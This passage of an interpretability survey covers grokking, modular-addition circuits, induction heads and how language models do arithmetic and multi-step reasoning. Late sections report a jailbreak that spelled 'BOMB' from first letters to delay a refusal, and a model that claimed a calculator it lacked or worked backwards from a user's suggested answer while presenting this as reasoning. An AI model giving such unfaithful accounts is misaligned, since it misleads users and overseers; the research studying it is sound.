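Several kinds of evidence support this account. The weights from the MLP neurons to the output scores consist almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each circle. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency (number of turns). Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the loss, while removing all frequencies except those five reduced it by 70%. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten directions from the MLP activations,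 the network did worse than random guessing.

### Gradual progress behind a sudden jump

The network reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs early on, while its accuracy on the test pairs stayed low. Its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training pairs. Power and colleagues, who first reported such delayed generalisation in 2022, called it grokking.

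Nanda and colleagues defined two measures based on the finished circuit to find out whether the network had been making progress before the jump. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five key frequencies remain in its scores, and it falls as the circuit starts to work. Excluded loss is the network's loss on the training pairs when those five frequencies are removed from its scores. Memorised answers are spread over many frequencies and should mostly survive this removal, so excluded loss rises as the network relies more on the circuit.

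| Phase | Epochs | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Training loss and excluded loss fall; restricted loss stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall; training and test loss barely change |
| Clean-up | 9,400–14,000 | Test loss suddenly drops; restricted loss keeps falling and the weights shrink sharply |

The circuit therefore forms well before the test results improve. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda replicated the result in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). They explain the delay by interference, in which the memorised answers add noise to the scores for new pairs and so hide the general algorithm until the clean-up phase.

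Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, probably drives the last two phases. The circuit can fit the training pairs with smaller weights than memorisation needs, so weight decay favours the circuit. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the networks never went from memorising to generalising. With enough training pairs, the training and test losses fell together, so even on this task networks can learn without first memorising and then suddenly generalising.

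The two measures explain the jump in hindsight, because they require the five key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues got from the finished network. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot predict when a jump will happen. Related tasks need different measures. According to *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), the number of dominant frequencies is a good sign of progress on modular addition, but the balance between sines and cosines is a better one on multiplication. In *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024), the jump became weaker as the number of addends rose from two to five.

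### How random weights become waves

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how a neuron comes to specialise in one frequency. They trained a simpler network, with 512 neurons and no attention, to add modulo 23. A neuron's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. During training, one frequency comes to dominate the others in each neuron. It tends to be one that starts out strong and whose waves in the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are already well aligned.

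A small early lead can be decisive if stronger frequencies grow faster. Suppose, as a simplification, that each frequency's strength grows at a rate equal to the square of that strength. Two frequencies that start at 0.10 and 0.12 reach 0.5 and 3 after eight units of time, so a 20% lead has become a sixfold difference.

One such neuron on its own gives a noisy answer. The trained network has many neurons for each frequency, with their waves shifted by evenly spaced amounts. He and colleagues proved that this arrangement cancels much of the noise when the network adds up the neurons' outputs. Most of their theory assumes neurons that square their input, but their experiments found the same pattern with the usual max(0, x). In most of their experiments, they trained the network on all possible pairs, which makes training more stable but leaves no unseen pairs to test.

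### The clock and the pizza

Adding angles with trigonometric identities requires multiplying cosines and sines. An attention head can multiply because its output is a value times an attention weight, both of which depend on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) concluded that a network with constant attention weights learns a different algorithm. They called it the pizza to distinguish it from the clock algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found.

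The pizza algorithm places the numbers on a circle in the same way, but then takes the midpoint between the two inputs. On the 12-hour clock, three pairs that add up to 1 give these midpoints:

| Pair | Angles | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 1 | 0° and 30° | 15° | 0.97 |
| 10 and 3 | 300° and 90° | 15° | 0.26 |
| 6 and 7 | 180° and 210° | 195° | 0.97 |

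All three midpoints are on one line through the centre, and doubling the angle of either direction along it gives 30°, the position of 1. Each of the other sums has its own line, and the lines mark out thin slices of the disc. The network can find the right slice using only absolute values, which neurons can compute easily, since |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, −z).

The pizza algorithm fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Using several circles helps, because numbers opposite each other on one circle may not be opposite on another. In a network with constant attention that added modulo 59, accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three. A formula for the pizza algorithm explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from one circle, compared with about 75% for the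 clock algorithm's formula. A network with ordinary attention needed only three circles to get every answer right.

Zhong and colleagues also trained networks between these two extremes. As reliance on variable attention increased across these networks, they switched fairly sharply from the pizza to the clock, and wider networks switched at a higher level of it. Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task met the researchers' standard for circular representations, and the researchers left the rest largely unexplained.

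Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute the claim that the two kinds of attention lead to different algorithms. They grouped neurons by frequency in hundreds of networks and examined each group's activations before the nonlinear step. Both kinds of network produced the flat disc of the pizza algorithm. So did a trained clock network downloaded from Zhong and colleagues, in which two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation. They argue that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

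They also challenge the original account of the network that adds modulo 113. Their argument builds on *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), by several of the same researchers, which found that neurons in the first layer are best described by adding a wave for each input, rather than by multiplying waves. On this view, all these networks approximate the Chinese remainder theorem, a rule for identifying a number from its remainders after several divisions.

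The shared disc is good evidence that the networks combine their inputs in similar ways. It does not explain why the correct answer's score depended strongly on the distance between the inputs in Zhong and colleagues' constant-attention network but much less in their ordinary one. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found this kind of dependence in the clock network's neurons too, so the networks may differ only in degree. Modular addition is therefore no longer a clear example of training producing different algorithms for the same task.

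### Why induction heads appear suddenly

Induction heads also appear abruptly, during the short stretch of training when Olsson and colleagues saw language models become much better at using earlier text. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) investigated why in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, using a two-layer, attention-only transformer. Each input contained two labelled handwritten characters, then one of them again, and the network had to give its label. The labels changed at random from one input to the next, so the network could not memorise them.

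The network first learned to choose between the two labels in the input, which made it right half the time. Its accuracy stayed there for a while, then rose quickly to 99.99%. To find out what had changed, the researchers used a method they call clamping, holding parts of the computation at their ideal values throughout training while the network learned the rest. For this experiment, they left only one head active in the second layer.

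| Part held fixed | How the network learned the rest |
|---|---|
| None | A plateau, then a change lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| All of the first layer's work | A sharper change, lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying the label to the output | A short plateau, then a change lasting about 50,000 steps |
| The first layer's work and copying | A nearly smooth improvement |
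| The first layer's work and matching | A smooth improvement |

The sudden change thus seems to come from three processes, each fairly smooth in isolation: passing information about the previous token forward, matching the repeated character, and copying its label. Each is of little use until the others work. Suppose the processes have strengths a, b and c, the strength of the whole circuit is their product abc, which should be 1, and training reduces the error ½(1 − abc)². If all three start at 0.1, the pressure to increase a is (1 − abc)bc, or about 0.01. If a is 0.1 but b and c are already 1, the pressure is 0.9, about 90 times as strong. Progress is therefore slow at first and speeds up as growth in each part increases the pressure on the others.

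These experiments identify parts that must combine, but do not establish an order in which they must form. They also show which part causes a delay when the data change. Networks took longer to learn matching, but not copying, when there were more kinds of character. More labels delayed only copying, which earlier accounts had mostly treated as easy. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might therefore delay induction heads in language models, although they tested only small networks on this artificial task.

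Watching training also helped explain why the finished network had several induction heads. Removing any one of them lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point. When the researchers trained the network with only one second-layer head active, it still learned the task, whichever head they chose, but more slowly. The extra heads may therefore mainly speed up learning. Wang and colleagues tentatively attributed the backup heads in GPT-2 small to dropout, but similar redundancy can arise without it, since Singh and colleagues did not use dropout.

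### What further training does to a circuit

After a language model's first round of training, developers often fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrower set of data. Prakash and colleagues reported in 2024 that fine-tuning, including fine-tuning on arithmetic, improved a Llama model's existing circuit for tracking which object is in which box instead of building a new one.

A change in how the model generates text can have larger effects. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from those before it. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared two autoregressive models, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-2-7B, with diffusion models that other researchers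 had made by training those two further.

They kept the 1,000 most influential connections in each model for each of four tasks. Two of the tasks, naming the indirect object and giving a year later than one in the prompt, depend mainly on earlier text. Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, depends on the whole answer, and filling in missing phrases depends on the text on both sides. In the table, overlap is the number of connections common to both models divided by the number found in either. The average layer shows how deep in the network the influential parts are.

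| Task | Overlap (Qwen pair) | Average layer (Qwen pair) | Overlap (LLaMA pair) | Average layer (LLaMA pair) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 19% | 17.5 → 20.4 | 9% | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Later year | 29% | 18.7 → 14.4 | 5% | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | 1% | 16.5 → 4.8 | 3% | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Missing phrases | 23% | 13.7 → 3.8 | 2% | 13.1 → 3.9 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that the converted models largely keep their old mechanisms for the first two tasks and reorganise them for the others. The depths of the influential parts support this better than the overlaps in connections do. On Countdown and missing phrases, these parts moved about 9 to 12 layers earlier in both pairs, much further than on the other tasks. But even at the highest overlap, 29%, the two models share only about 450 of the 1,000 connections, and the Qwen pair overlapped more on missing phrases than on the indirect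 object.

The comparison also covers only examples that both models answered correctly. Conversion raised the Qwen model's accuracy on Countdown from 24% to 48%, but the analysis excludes the puzzles that only the converted model solved, where a new mechanism would matter most. The comparison does not isolate the effect of diffusion either, because the training data and the way the models generate text changed together. Giving the original models the same amount of additional left-to-right training on the same data would help separate these causes.

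### From small networks to frontier models

A network's training history can explain why it has parts that seem to serve no purpose in the finished version. Besides its three main circles, Zhong and colleagues' pizza network had three others, which alone gave only 16.7% accuracy. Pairs of inputs that are nearly opposite on the main circles are close together on these. The researchers conjecture that the extra circles formed early to compensate for the main ones' weakness, and that weight decay later made them nearly irrelevant. A description of the finished weights would include the extra circles but not explain why they exist. Cammarata's recursive generalization is also a claim about training history, so testing it requires snapshots of a neuron during training as well as examples of what activates it at the end.

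Researchers do not yet have an account like this for how a frontier model acquires its abilities. The network that adds modulo 113 has one task, apparently one circuit, and about 3,800 training pairs, each repeated thousands of times. A large language model learns many tasks at once from text that mostly appears only a few times in training, and its mechanisms share components. If thousands of mechanisms formed abruptly at different moments, the overall loss could still fall smoothly. Measures like restricted loss would reveal a particular mechanism's progress, but researchers can define them only after tracing the finished mechanism, and they have traced the mechanisms behind only a small part of what large language models do.

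General theories of training may not explain how particular mechanisms form. Simon and colleagues believe a mathematical theory of deep learning is emerging, but they expect it to predict mainly broad statistics of learning rather than individual circuits. They also expect a theory that works for realistic networks to fail in many small, handcrafted cases, which may include the networks whose training researchers understand best.

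## Reasoning in several steps

Researchers can sometimes follow how a language model gets from a question to an answer, even without an account of its training. A model might complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" because it saw nearly the same sentence in training and stored the answer. It might also use shortcuts that each link part of the question directly to the answer. "Dallas" would make "Austin" more likely because the two names often occur together, and "capital" would do the same because Austin is one. Or the model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and use that to find the capital. Only this last route is multi-step reasoning, in which the network computes an intermediate result and then uses it.

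An experimenter can distinguish these possibilities by changing the intermediate result but not the question. If the model uses Texas to find the capital, replacing its representation of Texas with one of California should change the answer to "Sacramento", although the question still mentions Dallas. The answer would stay the same if it were stored or came from direct shortcuts.

### From Dallas to Austin by way of Texas

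*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports this experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. An attribution graph, which traces how features influence each other on one prompt, suggested two branches. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. Both branches then activate features that promote "Austin".

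When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave answers that were not capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Some features for places other than US states had to be activated more strongly to change the answer.

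The change in the answer is better evidence than the changes in other features. The researchers' procedure fixes the activations up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects on features before that layer agree with the graph automatically.

The graph also contains direct connections from the Dallas features to "Austin", so the model combines a shortcut with the two steps. The swap shows that the route through Texas can determine the answer, but it does not measure how much that route contributes on the original prompt, because the researchers set features to a negative multiple of their normal activation, which does more than remove them. Patel and colleagues found features for the unstated place on nearly all of the similar questions they gave a smaller model, so Dallas is not an isolated case.

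### A rhyme chosen before its line

An intermediate result can also guide text that the model has yet to write. Claude 3.5 Haiku continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the newline token between the two lines, before the model had written any of the second. They had expected the model, which produces one token at a time, to improvise the line and look for a rhyme only at the last word.

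Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the newline made the model write a different line that ended in "habit". Adding a feature for "green" at the newline also changed the last word, but adding it at any other token had no effect. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word in 70% of cases.

The word chosen for the end of the line also affects the words before it. In the graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons, which help produce "like a starving". With "rabbit" suppressed, the model replaced "like" with a word that suited "habit".

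The researchers call this planning. Their experiments support the claim that the model represents candidate endings early and writes towards one of them, but provide less evidence about how it chooses. The graph shows no step that compares the lines "rabbit" and "habit" would lead to. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their replacement model missed the features or because the model does not always plan.

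### Two routes to 95

To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two routes in parallel. One estimates the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 contributes to a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which leads to a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the exact last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 9 leads to a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. If "near 92" covers 88 to 96, only 95 satisfies both conditions.

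When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. But the graph for the answer itself contained the same features as before, for an approximate sum and a last digit. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. The explanation describes a correct way to add 36 and 59, so a reader could not detect the mismatch from the answer and explanation alone.

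The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in text that does not look like arithmetic, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995, which the model predicts. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. This is good evidence that the feature carries out a step of addition even when the text is not written as a sum. The researchers did not trace how the model first works out which numbers to add.

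A sum can also be one step in a longer calculation. On the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", which the model completes with 27, features for 4 + 5 promote the answer "9" and also activate features that use 9 in the multiplication. Features that recognise the form of the expression favour using 9 in the multiplication over giving it as the answer.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that language models do arithmetic with many simple rules of thumb. They studied four open models, mainly Llama3-8B, on problems such as "226 − 68 =". Using activation patching, they identified a circuit in which a few attention heads copy information about the numbers and the operator to the last position, where middle and late MLP layers produce the answer. A probe could read the answer accurately only from that position, and only from layer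 16 onwards. The circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96, where 1 is the full model's score and 0 is the score when every component is replaced by its average.

For each operation, about 200 neurons in each of those MLP layers, roughly 1.5% of the layer, were enough for high faithfulness. Many respond to recognisable patterns. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a property of just one input and pass information to later layers. No neuron has to identify the answer alone, as an invented example with three rules illustrates.

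| Rule | 138 | 152 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Result between 130 and 160 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Result ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Nikankin and colleagues automatically matched neurons to types of rule and classed 91% of the most important neurons as heuristics. A neuron counted as a match if the overlap between the problems that activated it and those the rule covered was above 0.6. A neuron could therefore match a rule that left much of its activity unexplained, and trying many rules on each neuron made a match more likely. The researchers conclude that models neither memorise the answers nor carry out a general algorithm. They also found that the heuristics were the main source of correct answers even early in training.

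### Addition by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reach the opposite conclusion about the algorithm. They propose that language models add by a version of the clock algorithm that researchers had described in small networks trained on modular addition. Ordinary numbers do not wrap around, so the proposed representation combines several circles with a straight line:

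h(a) = C × (a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …)

There is one cosine and one sine for each of the four periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100, which makes nine numbers in all, and C is a matrix fitted to the model's activations. With a single circle, the points h(a) would form a helix, like the thread of a screw, and the researchers use that name for the full version. Adding the angles of 36 and 59 on each circle gives:

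| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

As in the small networks, having several circles helps to distinguish neighbouring numbers, which are only 3.6° apart on the last circle but 36° apart on the one with period 10. The straight line helps to tell 95 from 195, which have the same angle on every circle.

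To test the fit, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a problem and replaced its activations for the first number with the helix's approximation of those for a different number. They measured how much this raised the score of the correct answer for the inserted number. For comparison, they also inserted the actual activations for that number, and a version that kept only the nine directions in which the activations vary most (the principal components).

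| Task for GPT-J | Actual activations | Helix | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

The helix preserves most of what the model uses for addition and subtraction. On the other three tasks, it does worse than the principal components, so the model must also represent numbers in ways the helix does not capture. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order did not preserve what the model uses for addition, so the formula is probably not just flexible enough to fit anything.

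In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for a and b to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, and MLP layers 19 to 27 use it to raise the score of the answer.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement arises because the two studies describe the models at different levels. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe how a layer as a whole represents numbers, while Nikankin and colleagues describe what activates individual neurons. For example, a neuron that reads from the circle with period 10 might be active for sums ending in 4, 5 or 6. Kantamneni and Tegmark would call it part of the machinery that handles the helix, and Nikankin and colleagues could call it a heuristic about the last digit. A difference between models cannot explain the disagreement, because both studies examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B.

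The accounts conflict over how the model gets from two numbers to their sum. A rotation uses one operation for every pair of angles, but Claude 3.5 Haiku's feature for adding 6 and 9 looks more like an entry in a table, with other entries for other pairs of digits. The helix for a + b at the last position could fit either account, although Kantamneni and Tegmark treat it as compelling evidence for the clock algorithm. If a model represents every number as a helix, any method that arrives at 95 could produce a helix for 95. A more direct test would be to insert an angle halfway between two digits. A rotation should move the result by half a step, while a table would have no entry for that angle.

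Both teams tested only problems that the models answered correctly, yet GPT-J got 19.5% of the addition problems wrong. Its errors could help distinguish the accounts. A slightly inaccurate reading of the circle with period 100 should give a wrong number close to the right one, whereas a missing heuristic should cause failures on the problems it would have covered.

### Heads that handle variables

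Arithmetic reuses the same numbers, so a model can learn facts about each of them. It has less opportunity to do this when a rule applies to any words. Given "cup tree cup, lamp fish lamp, door milk", a person will continue with "door", because the third word repeats the first. Psychologists write this rule as ABA, and the rule in which the third word repeats the second as ABB. Gary Marcus and colleagues tested seven-month-old infants on such rules in 1999 and argued from the results that the human mind processes symbols.

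Yang, Campbell and colleagues (*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2025) gave Llama3-70B such problems, using randomly chosen tokens. With two complete examples in the prompt, the model answered correctly 95% of the time. The researchers found three groups of attention heads that work in sequence.

| Heads | Layers | Where they attend | What they produce |
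|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | early | from the third word of an example to the earlier word it repeats | a variable, A or B |
| Symbolic induction | middle | from the end of the prompt to the third word of each example | the variable that should come next |
| Retrieval | late | from the end of the prompt to the word that has this variable | the word itself |

The symbol abstraction heads can produce a variable because they mainly pass on the position of the earlier word rather than the word itself. "Cup" in the first example and "lamp" in the second both repeat the first word, so both become A. The symbolic induction heads then continue the pattern A, A with another A, and the retrieval heads retrieve "door", the word that A stands for in the unfinished example.

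The researchers designed a patching experiment to separate variables from words. One prompt contains "cup tree cup" and ends with "door milk", while the other contains "tree cup cup" and ends with "milk door". The answer to both is "door". The third word is "cup" in both prompts, but it is variable A in the first and variable B in the second. Patching heads in the early and middle layers from the second prompt into the first moved the answer towards "milk", as would happen if patching transferred the variable B. If it transferred only words, the answer would still be "door".

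Ablating the most influential heads in any of the three groups quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to near zero. Ablating the least influential heads in the same layers had a similar effect only after almost all the heads were removed. The patching and ablation experiments each used only 20 prompts, but the differences were large.

A head's score as a symbolic induction head had a correlation of only 0.13 with its score as an ordinary induction head, but 0.82 with its score as a function-vector head. Function-vector heads carry a task from the examples in a prompt to a new case, and they are probably largely the same heads as the symbolic induction heads. For ABA and ABB, Yang and colleagues also explain how the model gets from the task to the particular word, which function vectors alone do not explain.

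The outputs of the symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads are most similar for words with the same role, but they also retain some information about the words themselves, so they are not perfectly abstract. The experiments provide good evidence of a code that works for arbitrary words. They don't show that the code is a variable, because with only two rules, "the third word is an A" and "the rule is ABA" convey the same information. Researchers could test this by taking an A from one pattern and checking whether the model uses it correctly in a longer pattern with a different structure.

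### When training produces such a code

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks the size of GPT-2 small from scratch on the ABA and ABB rules. They measured the average difference between the two rules' activations at the third word. They then added this difference to the activations on new prompts and counted how often the answer changed to the one the other rule would give. This flip rate is high if the network represents the rule the same way regardless of the words.

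| What the researchers varied | Less diverse training | More diverse training |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Number of different tokens | 100: 5% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |
| Share of tokens that always have the same role | all: near 0% | none: 98% |

The networks with 100 tokens and two rules solved new problems of the familiar kind despite a flip rate of 5%. Li and Webb attribute this success to a method based on simple statistics of the tokens. After much longer training, their flip rate rose sharply, as if the general method had replaced the statistical one.

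The architecture mattered much less. Removing the separation between queries, keys and values left the flip rate at 100%, and so did removing attention. The transformer learned the task in about 20,000 training steps. The network without attention took about 40,000, and how it carries out the task is unknown.

Li and Webb's transformers developed symbol abstraction heads, the first step of the method that Yang and colleagues had found, but not the two later groups of heads. Instead, the transformers applied the rule by gradually rotating the activations at the last position until the correct word reached the part of the activation space that determines the output.

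### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

These results bear on a 1988 paper, *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, in which the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that networks without symbols cannot explain why thought is systematic. Connectionism was the attempt to explain the mind with neural networks like those of Rumelhart, Hinton and colleagues.

The argument starts from the premise that mental abilities come in related groups. For example, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Llama3-70B's 95% accuracy with random tokens is systematic in this sense, since a model that can apply the ABA pattern to one set of words can nearly always apply it to another. But neither models nor people are fully systematic. Yang and colleagues point out that a problem's subject matter affects how well both reason, even when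 its logical form stays the same, and that traces of the original words in the model's variables might explain this. It is therefore safer to treat the premise as a strong tendency than as a law.

Fodor and Pylyshyn explain systematicity by the structure of thoughts. On their account, the thought that John loves Mary contains separate symbols for John, Mary and loving, and mental processes respond to how these are arranged. The same symbols can therefore form the thought that Mary loves John. The ablations in Llama3-70B support a similar link between structure and ability, because removing the heads that handle variables also removes the model's ability to apply the rule. Lindsey and colleagues found separable parts in Claude 3.5 Haiku too, using prompts in English, French and Chinese that asked for the opposite of "small". They could replace the part for "small" with one for "hot", "opposite"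 with "synonym", or one language with another, and the model gave the appropriate answer each time. Replacing "opposite" with "synonym" took six times the normal activation, so the parts are less cleanly separable than written symbols.

But networks can generalise to some extent without such structure. Li and Webb's networks with 100 tokens handled new combinations of familiar tokens at a flip rate of only 5%. Networks with this small vocabulary failed when training had tied every token to one role and the test reversed the roles. Symbols may therefore be unnecessary for generalising to more cases of the same kind but still important when a familiar word takes on an unfamiliar role, as when Mary becomes the one who loves.

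The evidence counts most against the claim that connectionist networks lack this structure. Training produced token-independent codes in Llama3-70B, which has no built-in variables, and in one of Li and Webb's networks, which has no built-in attention either. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that a symbolic architecture guarantees systematicity, whereas a network can be systematic but need not be. Li and Webb's results support this reply, because the same architecture learned a general code from diverse data but not from 200 examples. An explanation of systematicity in networks therefore has to include their training data as well as their architecture. Whether that makes it a worse explanation depends on whether human systematicity also needs the right experience.

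Fodor and Pylyshyn also anticipated that networks might acquire symbols. In that case, they argued, the network merely implements a symbolic system, as a computer's transistors implement a program, and the program provides the psychological explanation. Yang and colleagues see their findings as vindicating the claim that symbol processing is necessary, but as evidence against the claim that it must be innate. The claim that the network merely implements a symbolic system is harder to defend. If the variables retain traces of particular words, and those traces cause some of the model's errors, a purely symbolic description will fail to predict those errors, while a description of the activations could predict them.

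None of these experiments comes close to covering the full range of thought that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. They also argued that people can understand indefinitely many sentences built by nesting phrases inside each other, and a pattern of three words with one repetition does not test that ability.

### What writing the steps adds

A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can perform in sequence. Earlier studies that Lindsey and colleagues cite found that models sometimes fail on two-step questions because they finish the first step too late. If a model identifies Texas only in its upper layers, after the layers that look up capitals, it cannot use the result in that pass, even though its weights store the capital of Texas. Writing "Texas" first removes the problem because the word becomes part of the input, and the next forward pass can use it from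 the first layer.

Claude 3.5 Haiku depended on its own text in this way when a user tried to trick it. The user asked it to join the first letters of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block" and explain how to make the result. The features for the separate letters each contributed to the output "BOMB", but the model had no representation of the whole word until it had written it. Even then, it did not refuse until it had begun a reply. When the researchers activated a feature for making a bomb at the word "BOMB", the model could refuse at once. It had failed to combine the word with the request, which it normally did only after its own reply had put the two together.

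Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) sorted the sentences of reasoning models into types of behaviour and found directions that produce the same behaviours in the base model, the version from before this training. Steering the base model along these directions at suitable moments, without changing its weights, closed much of the gap in performance on mathematical problems. This suggests that the training largely teaches a model when to use abilities the base model already has. The timing came from the reasoning model, however, so the experiment does not show that the base model could have organised the steps by itself.

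Some sentences in a chain of thought affect the answer much more than others. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan et al., 2025) measured this by stopping the reasoning just before a sentence and letting the model continue many times. If the model reaches a certain answer in 80% of the continuations that contain the sentence, and in 30% of those with a different sentence in its place, the sentence makes a difference of 50 percentage points. Sentences that set out a plan or returned to an earlier step tended to matter more than those that carried out a calculation. A necessary step can still make little difference by this measure, because the model may write an equivalent sentence a little later.

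### When the written steps are not the real ones

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it describes how the model reached its answer, which is different from the faithfulness of a circuit. Most tests of this compare outputs. In one kind, the experimenter changes something in the prompt and checks whether the answer changes without the reasoning mentioning the cause. In the other, the experimenter edits the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. Chen and colleagues (2025) used the first kind in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* and found that models that had relied on a hint usually did not mention it.

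Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's written steps with its internal computation on three similar problems. One required the square root of 0.64. The attribution graph contained features for the square root of 64, so the written step matched the computation. Another required the cosine of 23,423, which the model could not work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. The model may have guessed, but the graph could also have missed part of the computation.

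In the remaining case, the user asked for the same cosine and said that the final answer, after multiplying by 5, should be 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. In its graph, features for the suggested 4 and the coming multiplication by 5 led to a feature for dividing 4 by 5. The model had worked backwards from the user's answer and presented the result as a step towards it. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or the division made "0.8" less likely.

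The output alone could easily mislead a reader, because the cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.76, which is close to 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's reasoning arrived at whatever number the user had proposed, which ruled out a lucky estimate. On the square-root problem, a wrong suggestion caused some hesitation in the text, but the model still found that the square root of 64 is 8 and gave the correct answer.

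The comparison suggests that written steps are less reliable when the model cannot do what they describe. Three hand-picked prompts are too few to establish this, and the researchers already had a good idea of what they would find. Their graphs also leave out why the model attended to the user's suggestion, so researchers can use them to identify a backward calculation on a particular prompt, but not to predict which other prompts will produce one.

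## Specialised modules, found and designed

The circuits described so far each serve a narrow task, such as adding two numbers or picking out an indirect object. A broader claim is that networks contain modules, much as the human brain has regions for language and for recognising faces. A module is a group of components that does one kind of work, and removing it has little effect on other work. If removing a group of neurons ruins both arithmetic and translation, both tasks share that group, so it is not a module for arithmetic.

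Evidence for modules therefore has to come from several groups and several kinds of task. The table gives invented drops in accuracy, in percentage points, for two networks.

| Group removed | Network 1, grammar | Network 1, arithmetic | Network 2, grammar | Network 2, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 2 | 30 | 27 |
| B | 1 | 28 | 25 | 28 |
| Random units | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A and B are modules in network 1, but in network 2 they are important without being specialised. To show that network 2 has no modules, researchers would have to find the same pattern for every group they could reasonably try. One failed search is not enough, because a search that tests neurons one at a time might miss a module made of directions that mix many neurons.

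### Language units

Neuroscientists find a person's language areas by comparing brain activity during sentences with activity during strings of non-words. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied this contrast, called a localizer, to language models. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, recorded the activations after every layer, and selected the 1% of units that most clearly responded more to sentences than to non-words. In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 units per layer, that is about 1,300 units.

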